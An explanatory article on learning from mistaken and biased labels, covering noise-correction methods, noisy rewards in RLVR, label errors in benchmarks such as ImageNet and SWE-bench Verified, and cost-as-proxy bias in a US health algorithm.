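Let η be the true probability that a certain kind of message is harmful. Let ρ₊ be the share of harmful messages that labellers mark harmless, and ρ₋ the share of harmless messages that they mark harmful. The share of these messages with a "harmful" label is then

η̃ = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η + ρ₋

A flexible model trained with cross-entropy learns the shares of the recorded labels, so the filter's output approaches η̃ instead of η.

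| True probability of harm | Output if 20% of labels flip at random | Output if labellers miss 40% of harmful messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

With random flips, a true probability of 0.9 appears as 0.74, but 0.5 stays at 0.5. If the company blocks every message with an output above 0.5, it makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels. But it needs about six times as many labels to estimate a true probability of 0.9 with the same precision. And if it wants to block only messages that are at least 90% likely to be harmful and sets the threshold at 0.9, it will block nothing, because no output can exceed 0.8.

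This result also assumes a filter flexible enough to output the right share for every kind of message. A filter with one weight per word can't do that, and flipped labels can change which weights give the lowest cross-entropy. *A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data* (2020) cites proofs that counting mistakes is robust to random flips, while most standard convex losses are not. If a filter makes mistakes on a share ℓ of correctly labelled messages, then with 20% of labels flipped it disagrees with the labels on a share 0.8ℓ + 0.2(1 − ℓ) = 0.6ℓ + 0.2. The filter with the fewest real mistakes therefore still disagrees with the fewest labels. Cross-entropy gives no such guarantee, because one confident prediction that disagrees with a flipped label can add a very large loss.

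The hesitant labellers do more damage. The filter's output exceeds 0.5 only if the true probability of harm exceeds 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. A message that is 80% likely to be harmful gets an output of 0.48, so it reaches its recipient. If these labellers also labelled the test set, 0.5 would look like the best threshold.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the company knows that its labellers miss 40% of harmful messages, it can lower the threshold to 0.3, because a message with a 0.5 probability of being harmful has a 0.3 probability of being labelled harmful. It can also build the correction into training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) proved in *Learning with Noisy Labels* that two such methods work for class-conditional noise, provided that the error rates ρ₊ and ρ₋ sum to less than 1.

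One method weights the two labels differently. A recorded "harmless" gets the weight α = (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which is 0.3 here, and a recorded "harmful" gets 1 − α, or 0.7. The "harmful" label counts for more because these labellers never give it by mistake.

The other method replaces the loss with one that is right on average. If the recorded label is y and the other label is y′, the corrected loss is

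ℓ̃(y) = [(1 − ρ(y′)) ℓ(y) − ρ(y) ℓ(y′)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

where ρ(y) is the error rate for messages whose correct label is y. Take the earlier message "Pay parcel fee", which is harmful and to which the filter gives a probability of 0.30. The ordinary loss is 1.20 if the label is "harmful" and 0.36 if it is "harmless". The corrected loss for a "harmful" label is (1.20 − 0.4 × 0.36)/0.6, or about 1.77, and for a "harmless" label it stays at 0.36. Labellers catch such messages 60% of the time, so the average is 0.6 × 1.77 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 1.20, exactly the loss that a correct label would have given.

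*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends this method to neural networks with any number of categories. Its "backward" correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the transition matrix. Its "forward" correction instead applies the matrix to the model's predictions before comparing them with the labels. If the filter gives a message a 0.9 probability of being harmful, the matrix converts this into a 0.54 probability of a "harmful" label, and the training program computes the loss from 0.54. The loss is then lowest when the filter's output before the conversion is the true probability.

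These corrections become less reliable as the noise increases. The denominator 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ is 0.6 for the hesitant labellers but 0.1 if both error rates are 45%. Dividing by 0.1 makes random fluctuations ten times larger. In an artificial test with 40% of labels corrupted, Natarajan and colleagues' methods still classified more than 88% of examples correctly.

The company also needs to know the error rates. Natarajan and colleagues treated them as settings and chose them by cross-validation, training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The company could instead ask experts to recheck a random sample of messages, or estimate the rates from a model's predictions, as a method called confident learning does.

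### Errors that depend on the message

Suppose that half of the harmful messages are open threats, which labellers always catch, and half are politely worded fraud, of which they catch 20%. Labellers still miss 40% of harmful messages overall, so the company lowers its threshold to 0.3. A message that is 95% likely to be polite fraud has only a 19% chance of being labelled "harmful", so the filter outputs 0.19 and still lets it through. But a message with a 35% chance of being an open threat gets an output of 0.35, so the company now blocks it although it is probably harmless. The average error rate is correct, but the threshold based on it is wrong for both kinds of message.

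A separate matrix for each kind of message would solve this, but the company cannot work it out from the noisy labels. For a message x,

P(recorded label j | x) = Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ(x) P(correct label i | x)

and the labels reveal only the left-hand side. Suppose 54% of the labels on one kind of message are "harmful". Perhaps 90% of these messages are harmful and labellers catch 60% of those, or 60% are harmful and labellers catch 90%, or 54% are harmful and labellers catch them all. More labels would measure the 54% more precisely without favouring any of these explanations.

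If one matrix of error rates applies to all messages, the company can estimate it from a few messages whose correct labels are certain, which researchers call anchor points. Suppose a bank confirms that 100 messages are fraudulent, and the labellers had marked 60 of them harmful. The labellers would therefore catch about 60% of all harmful messages. If the matrix varies from message to message, the company can use the fraudulent messages to estimate the error rate only for similar ones.

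Every method for instance-dependent noise therefore adds an assumption. Cheng and colleagues assume that similar examples have similar matrices, because people tend to mislabel similar-looking images in the same way. Their program picks out examples whose labels seem reliable, then trains a small network to estimate T(x). The loss penalises differences between the matrices of neighbouring examples. The method did better than existing ones on four datasets with artificial noise and two with real mistakes.

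Similarity alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. In the example with 54%, all three explanations could use one matrix for every message, which would satisfy the assumption perfectly. Choosing between them therefore depends mostly on the examples considered reliable, and reliable examples are hard to identify in the cases that matter most. If labellers mark 80% of polite fraud harmless, "harmless" looks like the well-supported label for it.

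### Memorisation, early stopping and sample selection

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on images with random labels, and the networks learned to reproduce nearly all of the labels. The labels were unrelated to the images, so the networks must have memorised them image by image. A training loss near zero is therefore no evidence that the labels are right.

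Networks usually learn broad patterns before they memorise exceptions. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 similar messages about parcel fees, all harmful, but 200 of them, chosen at random, are wrongly labelled "harmless". At first the filter gives each message a 0.5 probability of being harmful. The 800 correct labels outweigh the 200 wrong ones, so the probability rises towards 0.8 for the whole group. To reduce the loss further, the filter has to tell the 200 apart from the rest, using details such as a name or an amount. Learning to do this takes longer because those details differ from message to message.

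Early stopping ends training before much of this memorisation happens, usually when the loss on held-out messages stops falling. Sample selection uses the delay before memorisation to find likely mistakes. When the filter's output for the parcel messages is 0.8, a message with the correct label has a loss of 0.22 and one with a wrong label has a loss of 1.61. The training program can drop the messages with high losses or give them less weight.

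*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes several methods for learning from noisy labels. Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which selects low-loss examples for the other, so neither trains only on examples it picked itself. DivideMix separates probably clean examples from probably noisy ones and then applies semi-supervised learning.

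For polite fraud, the same procedure discards the correct labels. If labellers mark 80% of these messages harmless, the filter's output for them settles at 0.2. The mistaken labels then have a loss of 0.22 and the correct ones a loss of 1.61, and sample selection discards the labels with high loss. It may also discard correct labels on rare messages, such as the only threats in Spanish, because the filter has had few chances to learn them.

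### Human mistakes and deliberate ones

Researchers have mostly tested these remedies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, after changing some of the labels at random. This makes testing easy because they know the correct labels, but human mistakes aren't random. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats. If 18% of their labels are changed at random, about 100 cats end up in each of the other nine categories, including ships and lorries. Human labellers would probably label most of those 900 cats as dogs or other animals, and the mislabelled images would tend to be the blurred or unusual ones. Several hundred similar mistakes are much more likely than random ones to form a pattern that a model learns early.

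*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-N to test remedies for mistaken labels more fairly. People relabelled the CIFAR images, and in one version about 18% of their CIFAR-10 labels were wrong. Most earlier datasets with real mistakes lacked correct labels to check against. With CIFAR-N, researchers can train on human labels and still measure accuracy against the correct ones. According to the paper, it was unclear how well existing noise models captured real mistakes, so a remedy's success on artificially flipped labels is weak evidence that it will help with human labels.

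Deliberately wrong labels are the worst case for all these remedies, because an attacker can choose mistakes that break their assumptions. A fraud ring whose members worked as labellers could mark one type of fraud as harmless and label everything else correctly. If this affected 50 of 10,000 messages, the error rate would be 0.5%, and a correction based on that rate would change almost nothing. The false labels would also be consistent, so the filter could learn them as an ordinary pattern and sample selection would keep them. The company would do better to limit how many labels of any one kind come from the same people and to check a sample against evidence from outside the group, such as confirmed fraud reports.

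### Wrong reference answers in RLVR

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), mistakes can enter through the stored reference answer or through the program that checks answers against it. A widely used training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails. The training program then computes each answer's advantage:

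advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers pass, the two each have an advantage of 1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If no answer passes, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A wrong reference answer therefore misleads the model only if the model sometimes produces it, but in a classifier every wrong label adds to the loss. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call wrong reference answers "active" if the model can produce them and "inactive" if it can't. Inactive answers still waste training questions. A small Qwen model trained on 800 mathematics problems averaged 44.5% on six benchmarks when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and inactive, and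 36.1% when half were. It had scored 24.8% before training.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on the mathematics test MATH-500. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. The dataset listed only one answer for some problems that had several, and the checking program had failed to recognise some correct answers written in an unexpected form. They used language models and manual checks to remove such cases, which made up 16.4% of the data.

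They then trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the remaining wrong answers. It scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on other mathematics tests. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than it had before this training. The wrong answers had originally come from the model itself, so it found them easily and earned more than twice the average reward it earned with correct answers. As with pseudo-labels, training strengthened mistakes that the model already tended to make.

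Using random numbers as reference answers did even more harm, leaving accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below the untrained model's. This is surprising, since the model would rarely produce a given random number, but the harm may have come from the few lucky guesses that were rewarded. If one of 16 answers matches by luck, its advantage is 3.87, which pushes the model strongly towards whatever it wrote.

Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes made by people, using BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries. They checked 600 training examples, found errors in 372 and corrected them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This is the most realistic evidence in the dispute because the mistakes weren't introduced on purpose, but an error rate of 62% is unusually high. In their mathematics experiments,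 accuracy fell by only about 1.5% when a tenth of the reference answers were wrong.

### Where the 2026 results conflict

Other studies from 2026 found more tolerance of mistaken labels. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a Qwen model to write short programs and reversed all the test results for some groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the model's average score stayed within 1 percentage point of training without noise, and at 30% it was 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the interval for 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The score fell substantially once 40% or more of the groups were reversed.

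This is consistent with Zhu and Kang's result because the errors were of a different kind. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time the model returned to a problem, so a program wrongly rejected once would usually pass the next time. Reversing a group changes the sign of every advantage, so with a reversal probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. At 20% noise, it is still 60% of the correct advantage. Random flips shrink the filter's probabilities by the same factor. A wrong reference answer, however, causes the same error every time the model returns to the problem, and Plesner and colleagues state that they did not test persistent errors.

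They also found signs that the damage depends on more than the error rate. The model's final score was 0.884 without noise. With 10% noise, it was 0.883 when they reversed whole groups and 0.852 when they reversed individual test results. Reversing individual results can change which answers in a group look best, and those errors cancel out less. The comparison rests on only a few training runs. When a small language model predicted the test results instead of a program running the tests, the trained model's best score was 0.704.

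*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with Zhu and Kang's results. Both groups trained Qwen models on mathematics using persistent wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Yet Rahman and colleagues report that these models kept their gains when up to 70% of the reference answers were wrong, while Zhu and Kang found no safe level of noise.

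Part of the difference comes from the point of comparison. A model can improve considerably on its untrained version and still do worse than one trained on correct answers. Rahman and colleagues also trained only on problems that the model could already solve in some attempts but not all, so it was capable of answering every problem correctly. The contamination that Zhu and Kang found in the earlier data may also contribute. Rahman and colleagues replaced each correct answer with the model's most frequent wrong one, but a frequent answer that a checking program rejects may be a correct one in an unexpected form. Repeating their experiment with rechecked answers would show how much of the tolerance is real.

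This tolerance for wrong answers seems to come largely from what a model learned before RLVR. Llama models did worse on mathematics and science once half the answers were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on problems about graphs (networks of points and links), which are rare in pretraining data. On mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same at every noise level, so it was fitting wrong answers about as easily as right ones. A small Llama model did learn from data with 70% wrong answers after Rahman and colleagues had pretrained it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. Fine-tuning alone did not help much at this noise level.

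The studies also reach different conclusions about remedies. Cai and colleagues adapted the backward and forward corrections to RLVR. If the checking program accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the backward correction changes a reward of 1 to (1 − 0.1)/0.7 = 1.29 and a reward of 0 to −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In tests with artificial noise, models trained with either correction performed close to models trained without noise. In a test with a real checking program, they had a second model recheck some rejected answers to estimate how often the program rejected correct ones, then applied the forward correction. Average scores for four models rose by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

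Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction, even when given the true noise rates, had no consistent benefit when half the reference answers were wrong, and none on the database task. Their results probably differ from those of Cai and colleagues because the latter corrected mistakes made by the checking program, which can reject one correct answer and accept another to the same question. If the reference answer itself is wrong, the program rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts the same wrong one each time. An average error rate describes this pattern badly, as it did for polite fraud. Cai and colleagues found that the corrections still helped when errors depended on the format of the answer, but they did not test wrong reference answers.

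Yang and colleagues instead try to replace the wrong reference answers. They found that accuracy on questions with correct reference answers and accuracy on questions with wrong ones rise together early in training and diverge later, much as classifiers learn broad patterns before they memorise exceptions. Their program therefore replaces a reference answer with the model's most common answer if that answer is becoming more frequent and has stayed the same over time. With half the reference answers wrong and inactive, this raised the average score from 36.1% to 44.9%. Zhu and Kang did not test this method, so their negative results are not evidence against it. However, the method's theoretical justification assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong reference answer. When the model's usual answer is wrong, the program could replace a correct reference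 answer with it.

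## Mistaken labels in the data used for testing

A wrong label in the test set changes what people believe about a model, including whether they think it is safe enough to release. Unlike a wrong label in the training set, it doesn't change the model itself.

Suppose 5% of the labels in the company's test set are wrong and the filter is perfect. It disagrees with every wrong label, so it scores 95%, while a filter that copies the labellers exactly scores 100%. A filter that copies only some of their mistakes can also beat the perfect filter. If it repeats four-fifths of them and misclassifies another 2% of messages, it scores 97%, although its real accuracy is 94%.

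Mistaken labels can make a worse filter score higher than a better one only if the mistakes follow a pattern. If they are scattered at random, filters with real accuracies of 98% and 90% score 93.2% and 86% on average, so the better one still comes first.

### Confident learning

Rechecking every label in a large test set is expensive, so auditors often use a model to choose which ones people should look at. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a method that needs only the recorded labels and a model's predictions. Suppose labellers marked 200 of 2,000 test messages harmful and 1,800 harmless. The method then works as follows:

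1. The company splits the messages into four parts, called folds. It trains a model on three folds, predicts probabilities for the fourth, and repeats this until every message has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. A model that had seen the labels might have memorised the mistakes.
2. For each label, the program takes the messages that carry it and averages the probability that the model gave to that label. This average becomes the label's threshold. Suppose it is 0.70 for "harmful" and 0.90 for "harmless".
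3. The program counts a message as probably harmful if its probability of being harmful is at least 0.70, and as probably harmless if its probability of being harmless is at least 0.90. It leaves out messages that reach neither threshold. With more categories, a message can reach several thresholds, and the program then picks the most probable label.
4. The program enters the counts in a matrix, shown below.
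5. It scales each row up to the full number of messages with that label. In the first row, 8 out of 160 becomes 10 out of 200. In the second, 30 out of 1,500 becomes 36 out of 1,800. The estimate is therefore 46 wrong labels.
6. It flags the 46 messages for which the model most strongly favours a different label, and people recheck them.

| Recorded label | Probably harmful | Probably harmless | Left out |
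|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 152 | 8 | 40 |
| Harmless | 30 | 1,470 | 300 |

Using a separate threshold for each label helps when one label is rare, because a model trained on few harmful messages may seldom give "harmful" a high probability. If the threshold for "harmful" were 0.40, the program would count a message as probably harmful if the model gave that label a probability of 0.45, even though "harmless" was more probable.

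Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find all the mistaken labels and no others, even with imperfect predictions. The proof assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the correct label, and that errors in the predictions are too small to move them across the thresholds. Politely worded fraud breaks these assumptions. If labellers mark nearly all of it harmless, the method flags the few correct "harmful" labels as mistakes, and these are the same labels that sample selection would discard. The method's suggestions also need checking on ordinary data. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the errors that confident learning picked out and those that people recognised.

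### Errors in ten well-known test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied the method to ten test sets of images, text and sound. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item and chose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted the recorded label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it. The table shows five of the ten test sets.

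| Test set | Flagged items checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated errors in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet validation set (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500, a random sample | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average error rate across the ten sets was at least 3.3%. Workers confirmed that an average of 51% of the labels the program flagged were wrong, so a developer who deleted all the flagged labels would lose about as many good labels as bad ones.

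These rates are minimums because the workers checked only flagged items. For ImageNet, experts also examined 1,000 unflagged pictures and found a problem with 16% of the labels, which suggests a total error rate of about 20%. In most of these cases, the recorded label and another label both fitted, as can happen with a picture of a dog beside a ball, and the fault lies with a test that accepts only one. This was true of 9.1% of the unflagged pictures, while the other label was clearly right for only 3.2%.

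Correcting the errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the whole test set. But the ranking changed greatly when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at the mislabelled pictures for which workers had agreed on a better label. NASNet, a large model, ranked first on these pictures with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. To find out how common errors must be to change rankings on a whole test set, the researchers raised the share of mislabelled pictures by removing correctly labelled ones at random. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels when that share reached about 9%, up from 2.9%.

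One explanation is that large models are better at learning the labellers' consistent mistakes. Another is that the researchers used ResNet-50 to flag ImageNet's errors, and a picture entered this group only if workers agreed with the label that model suggested. ResNet-50 was therefore bound to do well on the corrected labels, and ResNet-18, which has a similar design, probably benefited too. The experiment shows that label errors can reverse a ranking, but it is weaker evidence that small models are better in practice. Northcutt and colleagues also leave the cause open. They advise developers to put good labels in the test set first, even if they can then afford only poorer ones for training.

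### Objects that nobody labelled

In object detection, a model has to draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, so a labeller can make a mistake by leaving an object out. If a pedestrian has no label, the test counts a correct detection of the pedestrian as a false alarm and doesn't penalize a detector that misses the pedestrian.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people search whole sets of images for objects instead of relying on a program to flag suspicious items. They then asked at least 11 people to name each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes, 9% in Pascal VOC, 40% in COCO and 60% in KITTI. Cityscapes and KITTI contain street scenes, so missing labels there matter for self-driving cars. Wrong names were rarer, at no more than 2.6% of the original number of objects in any dataset.

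The 60% figure makes the problem look larger than it is, because it includes objects in regions that KITTI's makers had marked "don't care". Many of the other added objects were small or partly hidden. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall that people named with high agreement, the missing objects came to 2.4% of KITTI's original total and 7.3% of COCO's. For KITTI, that is still 961 objects in about 7,500 images.

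Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of six detectors as largely stable, which is true on COCO but not on KITTI. On COCO, the best detector stayed in first place, though its score fell from 56.9 to 52.1. On KITTI, Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from fourth place to first, while the original leader, RT-DETR-L, fell from 78.5 to 27.3. RT-DETR-L had been fine-tuned on KITTI's labels, so it had probably learned to skip objects that the labellers skipped.

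The researchers also tested programs that search for label errors, which had done well on artificial mistakes. On these real mistakes, three published methods did worse than a list of the object detections that matched no label, sorted from most to least confident. For COCO, even that list found only about half the errors at its best cut-off, and 62% of its entries were false alarms.

### Audits of tests for language models

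Many tests for language models use a program to mark the answers. A model that did the task correctly can still get a lower score because the reference answer is wrong, which is a labelling error, or because the program is faulty or the question leaves out something the model needs to know.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model passes a task if its code passes a set of tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them had serious faults. These were mostly mismatches between the tests and the task description rather than wrong labels. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details,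 such as a function name, that the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 59.4% of those OpenAI audited and 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 found hard, so any faults in the other 362 would raise the 16% figure. Some models also passed faulty tasks because they had information about what the tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used memorized details from the software's release notes. Like the filter that copies its labellers, a model with such information can outscore a more skilled model that lacks it.

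OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Again, the faults were in the tests and instructions. Some of these faults raised scores, because tests that check too little let incomplete solutions pass. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If the engineers are right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so at least 14 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks.

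According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the research organisation Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in June 2026 and removed another 12. Together, these made up 42% of the original benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed similar. The 42% covers errors of every kind, so the share of wrong reference answers may be much lower.

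Earlier estimates of FrontierMath's error rate had been far too low. Epoch AI had reviewed a random sample of problems a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. The sample contained 35 problems, two of them with wrong reference answers, according to a secondary account on systems-analysis.ru. If so, the true rate of wrong answers could have been anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed an error rate of 10% and estimated that another 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time. Some of those problems may have gone unsolved because of errors in the benchmark.

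### Measuring rare failures

Results like these can influence safety decisions. OpenAI uses capability measurements in its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case that a model is safe. If a test of a dangerous skill rejects correct solutions, the model looks less capable than it is, and a developer may release it with too few safeguards.

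Wrong labels distort a measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose the company tests its filter on 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The filter blocks 99 of those, so it misses 1%. But labellers have also marked five harmless messages as harmful. The filter correctly lets those five through, and the company counts them as misses. It therefore measures 6 misses among 105 messages labelled harmful, a rate of 5.7%.

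Only 0.05% of the labels are wrong, but those labels account for five of the six apparent failures. Even if the company improved the filter until it caught every harmful message, the measured miss rate would still be 4.8%. The company could lower it further only by blocking harmless messages. The measurement error grows as harmful messages become rarer. With 10 harmful messages instead of 100, and the same five wrong labels, a perfect filter would appear to miss a third of them.

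Mislabeling harmful messages as harmless hides the filter's failures. Suppose 20 of the messages marked harmless are really politely worded fraud, and the filter lets them all through. The filter then misses 21 of 120 harmful messages, or 17.5%, but the company still measures a miss rate of 5.7%.

The company can find the five false alarms quickly by rechecking the six apparent misses. The 20 hidden frauds are much harder to find because they are among 9,895 messages marked harmless. Rechecking 500 of those messages at random would have about a 35% chance of finding none of the frauds. Confident learning would probably miss them too. An audit limited to failures, like the one of SWE-bench Verified, would not cover them, because the filter and the labels agree. The company would do better to focus its checks on risky kinds of messages that the filter let through, such as requests for payment,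 and to add fraud cases that a bank has confirmed.

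## Labels that are wrong in a consistent direction

Label bias is error that is in the same direction for the same kind of example. Unlike random errors, it does not cancel out in a large dataset.

### Why more data does not remove label bias

Suppose a model predicts a quantity, and the recorded label for an input x is

y = f(x) + b(x) + ε

where f(x) is the target, b(x) is a bias that depends on the input, and ε is random error that averages zero. A flexible model trained to minimise squared error learns the average label for each kind of input. As the data grow, the random errors cancel and the predictions settle at f(x) + b(x).

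As with the message filter, a model that copies the bias in the labels scores better on a test set with the same bias. Its expected squared error on that test set is the lowest possible, σ², where σ² is the variance of the random error. A model that predicted the target perfectly would have an expected squared error of σ² plus the average of b(x)².

For example, a health service wants to offer extra nursing to the patients with the greatest medical need, and it trains a model to predict their medical bills. In group A, bills average $2,000 per chronic condition. Patients in group B live further from a clinic and see doctors less often, so their bills average 30% less, or $1,400 per condition. A patient with five conditions has the same need in either group, but the model predicts a bill of $10,000 in group A and $7,000 in group B. If the service offers nursing to everyone with a predicted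 bill of at least $10,000, patients in group A qualify with five conditions, while patients in group B need eight.

Bills also vary at random, say with a standard deviation of $3,000 among similar patients. With 100 such patients, the service can estimate their average bill to within about $300, and with 10,000 to within about $30, but the $3,000 gap between the groups remains. On test patients from group B with five conditions, the model's typical error is $3,000, all of it from random variation. A model that predicted $10,000 for them, the same as for equally ill patients in group A, would have a typical error of about $4,200, so the service would probably reject it.

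### Cost as a proxy for need

A commercial algorithm used across the United States had this fault. Health systems used it to choose patients for care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments for people with complex needs. Such tools are applied to about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs for the following year. Cost was a convenient proxy label because insurers already record it.

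*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same algorithm score, using the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, according to laboratory tests and clinic measurements.

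The algorithm was good at predicting cost, the label it was trained on. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Dividing each group's average cost by its average number of conditions gives a crude estimate of about $4,400 per condition for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients, close to the 30% gap in the example above. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the difference in cost, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

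To estimate the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The remedy was to choose a better label. The researchers trained three new models, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

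| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as similar, though the third model's top group had about 40% more of the chronic conditions than the first model's. The racial make-up of the top group changed even more.

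The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some improvement was to be expected, since the new label included health and the manufacturer measured bias by counting chronic conditions.

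Doctors' review had corrected much less. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each level of the score. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

A better label can still be a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so counting diagnoses probably understates need in the same groups as cost does, though by less. The programme's real target is how much a patient would benefit from it, and the sickest patients may not benefit most. Measuring that benefit would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

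Removing some inputs may help when no better label is available. If the model in the nursing example received only the number of conditions, and the groups were the same size and equally ill, it would predict $1,700 per condition for everyone and rank patients correctly by need. Adding their neighbourhoods would improve its cost predictions but make the ranking less accurate, because the model could then distinguish the groups. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the hospital case to examine how the choice of inputs affects which patients a model identifies. Leaving out race alone was not enough in that case, because the algorithm still used past costs and other claims data. Removing those too would discard information about illness.

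A newer tool, AEquity, is meant to help developers compare labels before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests it on the same problem, using 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, and the same three labels in the table. The paper reports that AEquity can identify the least biased label from such a small sample. The tool can't help if every recorded label has the same bias.

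### Labellers' beliefs

When people assign labels by judgement, their assumptions can bias the labels. For example, labellers may prefer answers that agree with their views, or be more likely to mark text as offensive when it is written in a particular dialect.

African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, Alphabet's tool for scoring the toxicity of text. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as inoffensive.

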